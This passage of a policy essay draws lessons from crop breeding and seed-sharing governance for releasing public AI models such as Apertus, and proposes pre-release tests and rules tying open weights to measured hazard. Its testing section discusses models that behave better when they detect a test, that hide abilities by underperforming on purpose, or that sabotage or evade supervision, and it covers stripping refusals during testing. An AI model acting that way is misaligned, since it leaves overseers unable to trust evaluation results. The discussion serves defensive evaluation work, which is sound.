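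Breeders kept Lenape as a parent because its solids were so good. They released one of its offspring, Atlantic, only after repeated tests showed normal glycoalkaloid levels, and it became a commercial chipping potato. Sinden and colleagues report no reading above 18 mg in samples from two locations over two years. That is reassuring, though the Kennebec figures show how easily two locations can miss a problem. Lenape's sibling Seminole never exceeded 12 mg in three years of tests, so the same cross could produce a safe potato.

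USDA now recommends a limit on glycoalkaloids in new potato varieties, but the National Research Council notes that USDA does not require one, so testing by breeders is voluntary. The US National Plant Germplasm System, the public seed and plant collection, keeps the Lenape potato as a reference standard for high glycoalkaloids. Laboratories can use it to check that their tests detect high levels.

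### Genetically modified crops and the cost of delay

A crop with genes that scientists inserted in a laboratory faces separate and stricter approval. The National Research Council argues that in a case like the wild-potato cross, the hazard is the toxin, whichever breeding method produced it. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in more than 2,200 varieties, yet regulators count these as conventional. The stricter rules for genetic engineering make it more likely that somebody will notice a harmful change before sale, but they can also keep a useful crop from farmers for decades.

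Water Efficient Maize for Africa began in 2008 as an agreement between CIMMYT, the American seed company Monsanto and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, which helps African farmers access patented technology. The Gates Foundation had invested more than $100 million in it by 2018, according to Curry and Lorek. That is an average of more than $10 million a year, compared with the roughly $28 million CIMMYT spent on all its maize research in 2010. Monsanto let five African countries use its drought-tolerance gene without royalties, and researchers later combined that gene with one for insect resistance.

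By 2022 no country outside South Africa had released any of this maize. National biosafety rules were slow to take effect, and nobody had shown that the drought gene improved on the drought-tolerant maize CIMMYT had bred conventionally. Conventional breeding continued, and African countries released more than 230 stress-tolerant maize varieties between 2016 and 2019. A successor project, TELA, continued developing the modified maize, and Nigeria approved its first TELA varieties for farmers in 2024.

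Many of the objections were about ownership, which a toxicology study could not have addressed. Monsanto held an estimated 85 percent of patents on traits for genetically modified maize, weighted by planted area. Critics argued that genetic resources belonged to the small farmers who had selected and conserved them for thousands of years.

Delaying the drought gene probably did little harm, since farmers could get similar conventional maize. Delaying insect resistance may have done more harm, because the fall armyworm, a caterpillar from the Americas, spread through Africa in the late 2010s and caused serious losses.

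Golden Rice carries added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A severe lack of it can blind or kill young children, particularly where families eat little besides rice. The Rockefeller Foundation was already funding research on such a rice in 1985, according to Doyle. Scientists published the first version in 2000 and one with far more beta-carotene in 2005. IRRI and the Philippine national programme then bred it into local varieties, but an early line yielded poorly and they had to switch to another. Breeding problems as well as regulation therefore delayed the rice.

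By 2018 regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged Golden Rice safe to eat. The Philippines approved it as food in 2019 and allowed commercial growing in 2021, 36 years after Doyle's date for the early grants. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, took the government to court, arguing that the evidence on long-term safety was inadequate, that the rice could cross with other varieties and that more varied diets were a better remedy. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted commercial growing until the developers proved the rice safe. No other country had approved it for farmers to grow. It is hard to estimate how much the delay harmed children's health, because no country had grown enough of the rice for long enough to show how many families would choose it.

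A regulator can compare the cost of waiting with the harm that more testing might prevent. For illustration, suppose a product would bring benefits of $20 million a year, and another year of testing would have a 2 percent chance of finding a serious fault that would otherwise reach the public. Ignoring the cost of the tests, the extra year is worthwhile only if the fault would cause more than $1 billion of harm, since 2 percent of $1 billion is $20 million. A faulty potato variety is unlikely to do that much harm before somebody withdraws it, but a powerful AI model might, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

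### How the public models were checked

OpenEuroLLM says its base model, Prelude, has no refusal behaviour and warns against using it as a chatbot without further training and safety measures. In the same announcement, OpenEuroLLM says Prelude is not for high-stakes decisions and that its fluency "should not be mistaken for accuracy".

This resembles a breeder sending unfinished material to other breeders, except that anyone can download it. The warning helps honest users, such as a hospital or a school, see what work remains, though it does nothing to stop dishonest ones. This kind of release is reasonable for a 9-billion-parameter base model that is well behind the frontier, but it would be reckless for a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

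The Apertus team (Xu and colleagues) did more, training both models on example replies about safety. They took 13,765 of these from an outside dataset, a small part of the 3.7 million text examples used at that stage. The original replies refused some harmless requests and occasionally gave harmful answers to dangerous ones, so the team had one AI model rewrite them and another check them. In a separate experiment, the team repeated a small set of instruction examples five times near the end of pretraining. Benchmark scores improved but safety behaviour got worse, because the model had learned its few examples of refusals too narrowly. The team therefore kept the smaller amount of this data.

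Another fault was that the tested copies didn't match the original models, a kind of mismatch that certification is meant to prevent in seed. The software that converted the models for evaluation dropped a setting without warning, so the copies scored worse than the originals. A similar error could hide a dangerous ability, so testers should examine the exact files that the public will download. They can confirm that two files match by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the files' contents. Because a hash can't show whether a compressed version behaves like the original, each version needs its own tests. The Apertus team alone has released 16 compact models, according to EPFL's announcement of Apertus 1.5 (2026).

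Examining a model's outputs can reveal faults that do not show up in average scores. The Swiss team found that its model sometimes repeated stray instructions from a set of image captions, or applied the captions' fixed format to unrelated pictures. The usual checks on the dataset had not caught the problem.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, including Swiss ones. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these duties requires a safety test. The Act waives the first two duties for free and open-source models whose weights and basic details are public.

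The law sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", including open ones. It presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. For the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus, that gives:

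6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is 63 percent of the threshold, and the further training for version 1.5 brings the total closer to it. Prelude comes to about 5 percent. A public frontier model would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

Like the rules for modified crops, the threshold is weak because it depends partly on how developers made the product. As training methods improve, a model can become more capable without using more operations. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which helps if officials notice the model in time. The Act has no release committee, so a developer judges its own results and can publish without waiting for approval. The Commission can order a model off the market afterwards, but that would not delete the copies people already have.

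### Releasing to the whole world at once

Each country normally approves a crop variety through its own trials and committee, so a cautious government can wait to see how the variety does in neighbouring countries. Seed also takes several seasons to multiply, which slows the spread of a new variety. This helped in the case of the Lenape potato, because people in Canada found the fault while much of the crop was still being grown for seed.

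In practice, the least cautious country with a copy of a model decides for all the others whether it is released. Once a developer posts the model's weights on a public website, people almost everywhere can download them the same day. A government that would have refused approval can forbid companies to offer the model, but it can't keep the file out of the country.

Suppose ten countries each have a harmful product, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If the product is a crop that stays where farmers plant it, on average one country is harmed. If it is a model and the countries judge independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one country releases it, which exposes all ten. The countries could make such a mistake less likely by sharing their test results before any of them releases the weights.

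A public programme can still release a model in stages, but it has to widen access step by step instead of going country by country. It might start with its own staff, then admit selected outside testers, then offer the model to a growing number of people through a service on its own servers. At each stage it can watch for problems and shut the service down. It would publish the weights last, if at all. Until then, researchers cannot study the weights freely and a clinic cannot run the model on its own machines. The programme could partly offset these losses by letting approved researchers work with the weights inside a secure computing centre.

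### Tests for a public frontier model

The table below is a proposal for what a public frontier model should pass before anyone publishes its weights.

| Test | Who runs it | Result that stops release |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or computer attacks, after testers have trained away the model's refusals | Government specialists on secure machines | Non-experts get substantially further with the model than with tools already available to anyone |
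| Sabotage, deception and evasion of supervision during long tasks with software tools | Independent evaluators with full access to the weights | A serious case that the developers cannot explain and fix |
| Refusal of harmful requests and help with harmless ones, in every supported language | Local teams | An error rate above the published limit in any large user group |
| Advice on health, law and farming | Practitioners in each field | More dangerous mistakes than the service people use now |
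| Match between the tested files and the files for release | A separate laboratory | Any unexplained difference |

Testers need to remove a model's refusals because other people will do so once the weights are open. If a model on the programme's own servers refuses all of 3,000 varied attempts to misuse it, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on similar attempts is below 0.1 percent. That is useful evidence about the hosted service, but not much evidence about the safety of open weights, which depends mainly on what the model can do without its refusals.

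The people who built the model should not have the final say on these tests. Public breeders and a chip company evaluated the Lenape potato, and all of them wanted a potato that made good chips. Canada's mixed committee is a better example, but in a public AI programme, the government that pays for the model may also employ the testers. Safety institutes in other countries could run some of the tests, and their payment should not depend on the results.

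Unlike a crop variety, a capable model may behave better when it detects a test, so a clean result can be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks. If it never detects a test, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 test tasks without misbehaving. If it detects 90 percent of the test tasks and behaves perfectly in those, that chance rises to 74 percent.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reveal this. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, with users' permission. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the hosted service. They can look in its internal computations for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then alter those computations to see whether its behaviour changes. A model might also hide an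 ability by doing badly on purpose. A little training on similar tasks can expose this, because a sudden jump in its score suggests the ability was already there.

Testers also need to know whether their methods work. Laboratories that measure glycoalkaloids in potatoes can check their methods on Lenape, a variety known to contain high levels. An AI programme could keep several models with known hidden faults on secure machines and ask each testing team to find the faults without being told what they are. If a team misses most of them, its failure to find faults in a new model is only weak evidence that the model has none.

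Golden Rice shows the danger of asking for proof of safety without saying what would count as proof. The programme should therefore publish its pass marks before testing begins and give the testers a deadline. It can keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train a model to answer them. If a serious question is still open at the deadline, the weights should stay private while the tests continue. In the meantime, the programme can still offer the model on its own servers if it can control the fault there, so that a nurse or a translator can use it before testing ends.

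## Setting the terms for sharing materials and results

Public breeders receive seed that other people collected or bred, and pass on the varieties they make from it. In both exchanges, someone has to decide who may use the material, for what purpose, and whether anyone must pay. A public model programme has to make the same decisions about its training data and its weights.

### One pool and one contract

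For most of the twentieth century, breeders treated seed as the common heritage of humankind and paid nobody for it. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect in December 1993, recognised each country's control over the genetic resources within its borders. This helped countries whose farmers had developed valuable landraces, but it also threatened to slow breeding, because one wheat variety may have ancestors from twenty countries and few breeders could negotiate a contract with each country before making a cross.

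In November 2001 governments adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which replaces separate negotiations with one pool of seed and one contract. The pool covers 35 crop genera (groups of related species) and 29 forage species, and the treaty has 155 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). Everyone who orders seed from the pool accepts the contract, called the standard material transfer agreement, which dates from 2006.

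The German genebank IPK publishes the version it uses of the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*. The provider must supply seed quickly, free or at minimal cost. The recipient may use it for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but not to make drugs, chemicals or other industrial products. Anyone who passes the seed on must do so under the same agreement, and recipients must share the non-confidential results of their research.

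Recipients may not claim intellectual property rights that limit access to the seed or its genetic parts "in the form received". But they may breed a new variety from the seed, sell it and patent it. The wording does not settle whether a company may patent a single gene it isolates from the seed.

Whether a seller owes money depends mainly on whether other breeders can use the new variety:

| What the recipient sells | Payment to the treaty's fund |
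|---|---|
| A variety that others may freely use for research and breeding | Voluntary |
| A variety that others may not freely use in this way | 0.77 percent of that variety's sales |
| Any variety, if the recipient has chosen the ten-year alternative | 0.5 percent of all its seed sales for that crop |

A patent often triggers the compulsory payment, but plant variety protection normally does not, because it lets other breeders use a variety as a parent. A company that sells $10 million a year of a patented wheat bred from the pool owes $77,000 a year. If its wheat seed sales total $20 million, the alternative would cost it $100,000. The alternative is cheaper only for a company that gets more than about 65 percent of its sales in a crop from restricted varieties.

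The payments go to a Benefit-sharing Fund for projects in developing countries, not to the country that supplied the seed. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), a note from the United Nations agency that hosts the treaty, lists everything the fund had received by 16 May 2025. Users of the pool had paid $824,680, or 2.2 percent of the $36.9 million total. One Dutch company, Nunhems, paid $732,301 of that, and only five other users paid anything. Governments gave 90 percent of the total, with Norway and Italy giving the most.

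If every user had paid at the 0.77 percent rate, the money would correspond to about $107 million of seed sales since the fund began work in 2009. The world's seed companies sell tens of billions of dollars of seed every year. Some of the shortfall arises because a variety bred from a cross made in 2010 might not reach the market until 2020. The contract also requires no payment from a company that leaves its varieties open to other breeders, and companies can avoid signing it by breeding from their own collections.

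The fund is useful on a small scale. According to FAO's *The Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), the current round supports 28 projects in 45 countries, including farmer field schools in Lesotho, Malawi and Zimbabwe that test and multiply local crops. Still, countries benefit from the treaty mainly through the seed they receive.

Individually negotiated deals have raised more money, though not a lot. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement covering genetic resources more broadly, users negotiate terms with the country that supplies the resources. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026) added up reports from 22 countries and found about $50 million in payments over an average of eight and a half years. Including payments for traditional knowledge, they put the average at $280,000 per country per year. To work out its net gain, a country would have to subtract the cost of negotiating and enforcing the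 contracts.

### No agreement in Lima

In 2013 the treaty's governing body set up a working group to get more money from users. After the group had met fourteen times, governments met in Lima in November 2025 to settle the matter, but they disagreed about three things.

One dispute was over how to charge. Developing countries wanted every user to take out a subscription, while many rich countries wanted to keep the option of paying only for particular products. Another was over whether to extend the pool to all crops, which most developing countries resisted because they wanted to keep control of their own plants. The third was over digital sequence information, the record of a plant's DNA. A breeder who finds a useful gene in a public database may never need to order the seed, and so may never sign the agreement. Many rich countries did not want the agreement to cover this data because it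 had no agreed definition.

On the last evening the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed adopting a revised contract at once and fixing the payment rates at the next session. Delegates received the text late and only in English. Switzerland, Norway, the United States and others supported the proposal. India, speaking for Asia's developing countries, Latin America and the Near East, opposed it, as did the African group. The governing body works by consensus, so it only noted the proposal in its report, and the 2006 agreement still applies.

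*Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), an article for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, says the compromise clearly favoured developed countries. The trade press took the opposite view, and Seed World's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* treats the result as the loss of a deal the world urgently needed. The countries that refused had a fair point, since the chair was asking them to accept a contract before anyone had agreed the price. But they were left with a system in which users pay an average of about $50,000 a year.

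Governments have tried a voluntary approach to sequence data outside the treaty. According to Keating's *COP16*, they agreed at a biodiversity summit in 2024 that companies using such data should pay part of their profits or revenue into a new Cali Fund. The treaty's experience with voluntary contributions is discouraging. Seed industry associations had given its fund $1.4 million over the years, but FAO recorded nothing from them in 2023–2025.

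### Consent and payment for training data

Training data is more like a DNA sequence than a bag of seed, because a developer can copy a web page without asking its author or signing anything, and the author may never know.

The Apertus team, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, relied on the opt-outs in websites' robots.txt files, which list what automated collectors may copy. They applied the preferences that website owners had set by January 2025, even to older text. They also removed post-training datasets whose licences did not allow this use.

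An opt-out is weaker than consent because people who don't object are assumed to agree. Only the website's owner can opt out, so a poet whose work appears on someone else's site has no say. An owner who objected in March 2025 was too late for the first version of Apertus. The team can exclude that site from a future model's training data, but it can't remove the text from weights that people have already downloaded.

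The team also made the model less likely to reproduce its training text word for word. It used the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when adjusting the weights, so that the model does not learn to predict them in that passage. The model then has to guess the missing tokens to reproduce the passage. If there were ten gaps and it guessed each correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even of text that the model had been trained on 128 times. The method helps protect a novelist's text from being reprinted, but it does not prevent a model from learning to write in a similar style.

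These limits probably reduce performance somewhat. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose SEA-LION project adapted Apertus, said so in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, called the effect a slight gap in quality. Neither gave a measurement. Apertus also had less computing power than its commercial rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of its weakness comes from the missing text.

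Paying every author a share of sales would achieve very little. Suppose the companies that host a model like Apertus earned $10 million a year from it and paid the treaty's 0.77 percent to the owners of its 15 trillion training tokens. The owner of a 1,000-token article would receive about 0.0005 cents a year. If the companies gave up half their revenue, the owner would receive about 0.03 cents a year.

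A public programme would do better to pay at the start for material it could not otherwise get. It could hire Quechua speakers to record conversations or pay a publisher for school textbooks, under contracts that specify whether others may reuse the data. Contributors would know what they had agreed to and would be paid whether or not the model succeeded. For private data, the programme should require people to opt in, as Proton does with feedback from Lumo users.

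The programme also needs to record the terms of each dataset before training. If one supplier forbids redistribution, the programme cannot publish its full training data, so other teams cannot exactly reproduce the model.

### The argument over ownership at CGIAR

When CGIAR's centres began to consider owning what they made, their advisers disagreed about whether a public body should own anything. Jefferson traces the debate from 1990 to 2020 and sorts the participants into three groups.

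Maximalists wanted the centres to use patents and similar rights widely. They believed that advanced biotechnology would feed more people, that companies would develop it only with strong legal protection, and that a centre with its own property could bargain with them. Rejectionists thought ownership contradicted CGIAR's purpose. They wanted the centres to do only the work companies neglected, and to campaign against the spread of patents on plants and animals. Adaptationists disliked or doubted the trend but expected it to continue. They advised the centres to learn the law, claim rights sparingly and watch the cost, since spending on patent lawyers left less money for breeding.

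All three views appeared in a 1998 report by a panel that included people from industry. Jefferson shows that the adaptationists gradually won. In 2012 CGIAR adopted its Principles on the Management of Intellectual Assets, which describe research results as global public goods and allow "prudent and strategic use" of intellectual property. Under guidelines issued the next year, a centre should weigh the decision carefully before applying for intellectual property rights, normally in a written report that gives its reasons, the expected benefits and the risks of not applying.

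Jefferson then counted what the centres did between 2012 and 2021:

| Type of claim or agreement | Number |
|---|---|
| Patent filings | 52 |
| Applications for plant variety protection | 7 |
| Limited exclusivity agreements, 2012–2016 | 29 |
| Limited exclusivity agreements, 2017–2021 | 273 |

Even the 52 patent filings overstate the number of inventions, because an application could be counted again each time it moved to a new stage or country. Patent offices had granted only three by 2022. IRRI made 38 of the 59 applications of both kinds.

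According to Jefferson, ownership neither brought in much money, as supporters had hoped, nor greatly distorted the centres' research, as opponents had feared. The larger change, which patent figures don't show, was a rise in limited exclusivity agreements from about six a year to about 55, mostly between CIMMYT and seed companies. The count doesn't measure how restrictive these contracts are, since one might cover a single hybrid in one country or something much more valuable.

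### Patents as a defence, exclusivity as an incentive

A centre that wants everyone to use its invention usually need only publish it, which costs little. Nobody else should then be able to patent the same thing, because it is no longer new.

Publishing a method does not stop a company from patenting an improvement to it. Suppose a centre publishes a way to produce hybrid rice seed, and a company patents a small change that makes the method practical. The centre may need the company's permission to use the improved version. If the centre had patented the original method, the company would also need the centre's permission, and the two could exchange licences. CGIAR's advisers accepted this reason for patenting as early as 1992. A panel in 1994 added that any centre with a patent should license it to developing countries without charge.

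The 2012 principles allow a centre to give one partner sole commercial use of a product if that is necessary to improve it or to reach more people. The centre must keep this exclusivity as narrow as possible in time, territory or type of use. Public researchers must still be able to work with the product, and others must be able to use it in a food emergency.

A small seed company may need such a deal because the first seller pays costs that later sellers avoid. In an invented example, a company spends $200,000 on official trials, a first seed crop and demonstration plots for a new variety. It then sells 1,000 tonnes a year at a margin of $100 a tonne, earning $100,000. If three rivals enter in the second year, the four companies split the market equally and the margin falls to $50, the first company then earns only $12,500 a year. It would not recover its money until the end of the ninth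 year, so it would probably not make the investment. With two years of exclusivity, it would recover its money at the end of the second year.

In the example, the second year of exclusivity costs farmers $50,000 more than open competition would. That is worth paying if they would otherwise not get the variety, but not if another company would have sold it anyway. A centre can find out by first offering the variety to everyone and granting exclusivity only if nobody takes it up.

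Companies that adapt public models rarely need a deal like this. A company that adapts Apertus to summarise hospital notes may keep its adapted version private while rivals still have the original. A public programme therefore has little reason to give any company exclusive rights to the original weights.

### The open-source seed pledge

Rejectionists wanted seed to stay free, but giving it away does not guarantee that, because a company can cross a free variety with its own material and patent the offspring. Programmers had faced the same problem and written "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to offer it on the same open terms.

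The Open Source Seed Initiative in the United States wanted a licence like that for plants. A binding contract took pages of legal text, too much for a seed packet, so the founders settled for a short pledge not to restrict others' use of the seed or its descendants. Anyone who passes on the seed has to pass on the pledge too.

A binding licence is harder to apply to seed than to software. Programmers own the copyright in a program as soon as they write it, and can attach conditions to that right. Breeders must apply for a patent or plant variety protection, which costs money. Without one, they can rely only on a contract, which binds the person who accepted it but perhaps not a neighbour who picks up spilled grain. Proving that a variety descends from pledged seed may also require a DNA test and a reliable pedigree. A German group, OpenSourceSeeds, uses a licence despite these obstacles.

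A condition that applies to all descendants also discourages some users. A company that wants to combine a pledged tomato with its own patented trait cannot restrict use of the result, so it will probably choose another parent. The treaty's contract lets the company restrict the result in return for a payment. This probably gets the seed into more breeding programmes, though it protects the freedom to use the seed less well than the pledge does.

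### Licences for models

Model developers mostly choose among three arrangements.

| Terms | What users may do | What the owner can do about misuse | Closest crop practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Run, change and sell the model, and keep changes private | Almost nothing | A public variety that anyone may breed from |
| A licence with limits on use | The same, within the limits | Sue, if the owner finds out | The treaty's transfer agreement |
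| A hosted service | Send requests | Refuse a request, investigate or close the account | A hybrid whose parent lines stay with the breeder |

Apache 2.0 requires users to keep the copyright notices, include the licence text and mark files they have changed. It grants them the contributors' patent rights in the work, but anyone who sues over patents in the work loses those rights. It has no copyleft condition. Apertus uses it for its weights, code and documentation, and OpenAI chose it for two open-weight models in August 2025, as Linåker and colleagues note.

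Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids certain uses, requires products to display "Built with Llama" and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. These terms also apply to Latam-GPT. A model with such limits is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition. Linåker and colleagues call the marketing of restricted models as open source "openwashing".

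Limits on how a model may be used mainly affect honest people. A hospital's lawyers will read the list of forbidden uses and may reject the model because one item is vague. A criminal gang will ignore the list, so the limits do almost nothing to prevent the model's use for weapons or hacking. They can still help against a large company, which has a reputation and assets to lose.

Hosting a model gives its owner control over it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the decision to grant or withhold weights as a tool of governance, alongside licences and shared rules. The paper builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can look after fisheries and pastures for centuries if they set boundaries, monitor how members use the resource and punish abuse in proportion. A programme can do all three when it runs the model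 on its own servers, but it can't do any of them effectively once it publishes the weights.

An open model can also be offered as a hosted service. From the first release, businesses could use Apertus through Swisscom's platform, and the public could use it through the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-commercial service.

### Should a public frontier model have open weights?

One argument for publishing a model's weights is that outside researchers can then study its internal computations, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and look for faults that its owner missed or does not want to discuss. Teo told Swissinfo that AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because researchers need to know what data went into a model and how its developers trained it.

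Having its own copy of a model also makes a user less dependent on the supplier. Officials in the Swiss canton of Ticino have decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, including personal papers from the migration office. A canton with its own copy doesn't have to worry that a supplier will raise the price or withdraw the model. A public host is safer than a company in some respects, but governments change, and users abroad, such as a clinic in Peru, can't vote in Swiss elections.

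Open weights also let people build things the original team would never have had time to build. By September 2026 users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. But releasing a model openly does not guarantee that people will use it. The Zurich agency Liip had tested Apertus but not yet used it for a client, and research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face receive 99 percent of the downloads. A strong public model would probably be among that 1 percent.

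The case against releasing a capable model's weights is that people can strip out its refusals and misuse it, and nobody can recall the copies. The risk can also grow after release, as people connect the same weights to better software tools.

Supporters reply that criminals can already use other open models, so one more changes little. This is a good argument for today's public models, which are weaker than many that companies give away. It would not apply to a public frontier model that was clearly stronger than anything else people could download. Supporters also point out that defenders need strong models, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers find them, but a hosted service can meet most of that need. Published weights mainly allow deeper research, private use and independence from the host. They also allow unsupervised use, which is most valuable to the people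 the programme wants to stop.

Apertus's four million downloads have been harmless, but the model is too weak for a government to infer from them that a frontier model would be equally harmless.

Sharing the weights with a limited group, an arrangement that resembles the seed treaty's contract, works badly for dangerous files. Suppose 50 universities hold copies, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of losing its copy to a thief or a careless employee. The chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent in the first year and 92 percent over five years. If the universities' researchers instead work with a single copy inside a secure computing centre, only that centre needs guarding.

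### Tying openness to measured hazard

The procedure proposed below uses the results of the pre-release hazard tests. It keeps the weights private in doubtful cases because nobody can undo a release.

The programme's published pass marks should include two limits on danger. The first is relative to tools that anyone can already get. The second is absolute, such as a level of help with biological weapons that no public model may give to a non-expert. The absolute limit is needed because the relative one can rise with each release. If each new model may be 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases in a row could raise the available danger by 63 percent without any single increase looking serious.

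| What the tests find | Weights | Use by the public |
|---|---|---|
| The model is within both limits | Publish under Apache 2.0, with data, code and documentation | Anyone may run it, and the programme also offers a hosted version |
| The results conflict, or a serious question is still open | Keep private, with access for researchers in a secure centre | Hosted service, if it can control the possible danger |
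| The model exceeds a limit, but the hosted service can control the danger | Keep private, with very few copies | Hosted service with monitoring, and identity checks for the riskiest abilities |
| The model exceeds a limit, and the hosted service can't control the danger | Keep private, under the tightest security | None |

The programme should consider the training data and code separately from the weights. It can usually publish its Quechua recordings and school textbooks while withholding the model, but it should keep a dataset private if the tests show that training on it gives a model a dangerous skill.

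When the programme withholds weights, it should give its reasons in writing, as CGIAR's centres do when they want a patent. It should name the test the model failed, describe what users lose and set a date within a year for the next test. If the model then comes within both limits, perhaps because better defences have made its abilities less dangerous, the programme publishes the weights. If nobody runs the test on time, the weights stay private, and the programme has to explain the delay to the people who paid for the model.

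## Reaching users and working beside private firms

Even when a variety is shared on good terms, it reaches farmers only if somebody multiplies the seed, keeps it pure, bags it and gets it to a place where they can buy it before planting. CIMMYT spent almost twenty years breeding maize that hardly anyone would multiply and distribute.

### Seed that farmers could save

Ernest Sprague, who took over CIMMYT's maize programme in 1970, had worked on hybrids in India, where public agencies produced most of the hybrid seed, slowly and with uneven quality. He had also seen Thailand become a leading maize exporter by growing an open-pollinated variety from Guatemala. He concluded that no developing country with small farms should be working on hybrids, and CIMMYT bred only open-pollinated varieties. George Sprague, an American maize geneticist and no relation, disagreed, pointing to Kenya, where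 smallholders were already buying hybrid seed.

CIMMYT had trained many of the scientists in national programmes, and most countries without an established hybrid programme followed its policy. By the 1980s two-thirds of the maize varieties that public programmes released in the tropics and subtropics were open-pollinated.

Curry and Lorek report that by 1986 farmers grew improved open-pollinated varieties on only 11 percent of the tropical and subtropical maize area, excluding Brazil's large commercial farms. They grew hybrids on another 16 percent, and breeders had developed most of those hybrids without CIMMYT. Farmers grew neither on the remaining 73 percent.

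The main obstacle was seed supply. CIMMYT had chosen seed that farmers could save because it wanted to help them, but this made the seed a poor business for seed companies. In a hypothetical market, 10,000 farmers each plant 20 kg of maize seed a year, and a seed company earns a margin of $500 a tonne and has fixed costs of $60,000 a year. If the farmers grow a hybrid and buy new seed every year, the company sells 200 tonnes a year and makes $40,000. If they grow an open-pollinated variety and buy fresh seed only every fifth year, it sells 40 tonnes a year and loses $40,000.

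A few companies sold open-pollinated seed anyway, as a sideline in Zimbabwe and to win future hybrid customers in Thailand. Elsewhere, supply mostly depended on aid projects, and the quality varied. Edwin Wellhausen, CIMMYT's first director general, wrote in 1978 that in 32 years he had failed to interest governments or companies in producing open-pollinated seed in volume.

Public agencies could in principle have filled the gap. The World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme invested heavily in public seed production after the Green Revolution. Thailand supplied its farmers with open-pollinated maize largely through the public sector, but few other countries managed to do the same. An opinion article in Seed World, a trade magazine, overstates the failure when it claims that these schemes "invariably collapsed" and left public breeders with no outlet for their varieties.

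### Free parent lines for seed companies

After Sprague left CIMMYT in 1984, its breeders went back to hybrids. In 1988 CIMMYT made its first 100 inbred lines available free to public programmes and companies. Ten years later, 58 percent of the hybrids that private companies released in the tropics and subtropics contained some CIMMYT germplasm. That figure doesn't measure how widely farmers planted these hybrids, and the CIMMYT material may have been only a small part of their pedigree. But it does show that companies found the material worth using when they could have bred without it.

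CIMMYT mainly wanted to help small and medium-sized local companies, which had little or no research of their own. With its support, they could sell hybrid seed more cheaply than the multinationals and serve areas the multinationals ignored. The number of seed companies in eastern and southern Africa quadrupled between 1997 and 2007. In Mexico, locally owned companies grew from 20 in 1995 to 114 in 2015, and their share of maize seed sales rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 31 percent in 2016. Policy changes probably helped too, since African governments and donors were supporting local seed companies and subsidising farmers' purchases of seed and fertiliser.

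CIMMYT gave up some openness to reach users. It signed limited exclusivity agreements and set up consortia whose members pay a modest fee for first access to selected inbred lines.

CIMMYT also tried to develop maize that would let farmers save seed without giving up high yields. Some plants can make seed without sex, a process called apomixis, and the offspring are copies of the parent. An apomictic hybrid would keep its yield when farmers resowed the grain. CIMMYT worked on this for more than a decade with a French public research office and three multinational seed companies, but they never produced an apomictic maize hybrid.

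Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades, who wrote this history and had both worked at CIMMYT, call the early policy well-meaning but patronising. They estimate that it delayed public hybrids and the growth of small seed companies by about ten years, though this is an informed judgement that can't be calculated exactly. In the 1970s most governments and donors expected the state to produce seed, so there might have been no companies to use free inbred lines in many countries. The estimate is more convincing for countries like Kenya and Zimbabwe, where strong national programmes and a working seed industry showed that smallholders would buy hybrids, even on dry land with little or no fertiliser.

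The newer approach may also have missed the poorest farmers. Hybrids have reached 40 percent of the maize area in the rain-fed regions of Mexico where most of the local companies work, but Byerlee and Edmeades doubt that the companies reach many of the poorest farmers in the south. Roberta Gerpacio, a CIMMYT economist, warned in 2003 that companies in Asia would probably be reluctant to serve farmers on marginal land. CIMMYT claimed in 2023 that seed growers in eastern and southern Africa were producing 165,000 tonnes a year of its stress-tolerant maize seed, enough for 7.4 million households. That is about 22 kg per household, roughly what one hectare needs. The figure covers seed produced and does not show which households planted it.

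### When companies take over the breeding

American public breeders long supplied parent lines to companies. In 1972, for example, Iowa State University released an inbred line called B73, which became a parent of many commercial hybrids. Public breeders kept developing inbred lines long after the large companies had built strong research programmes.

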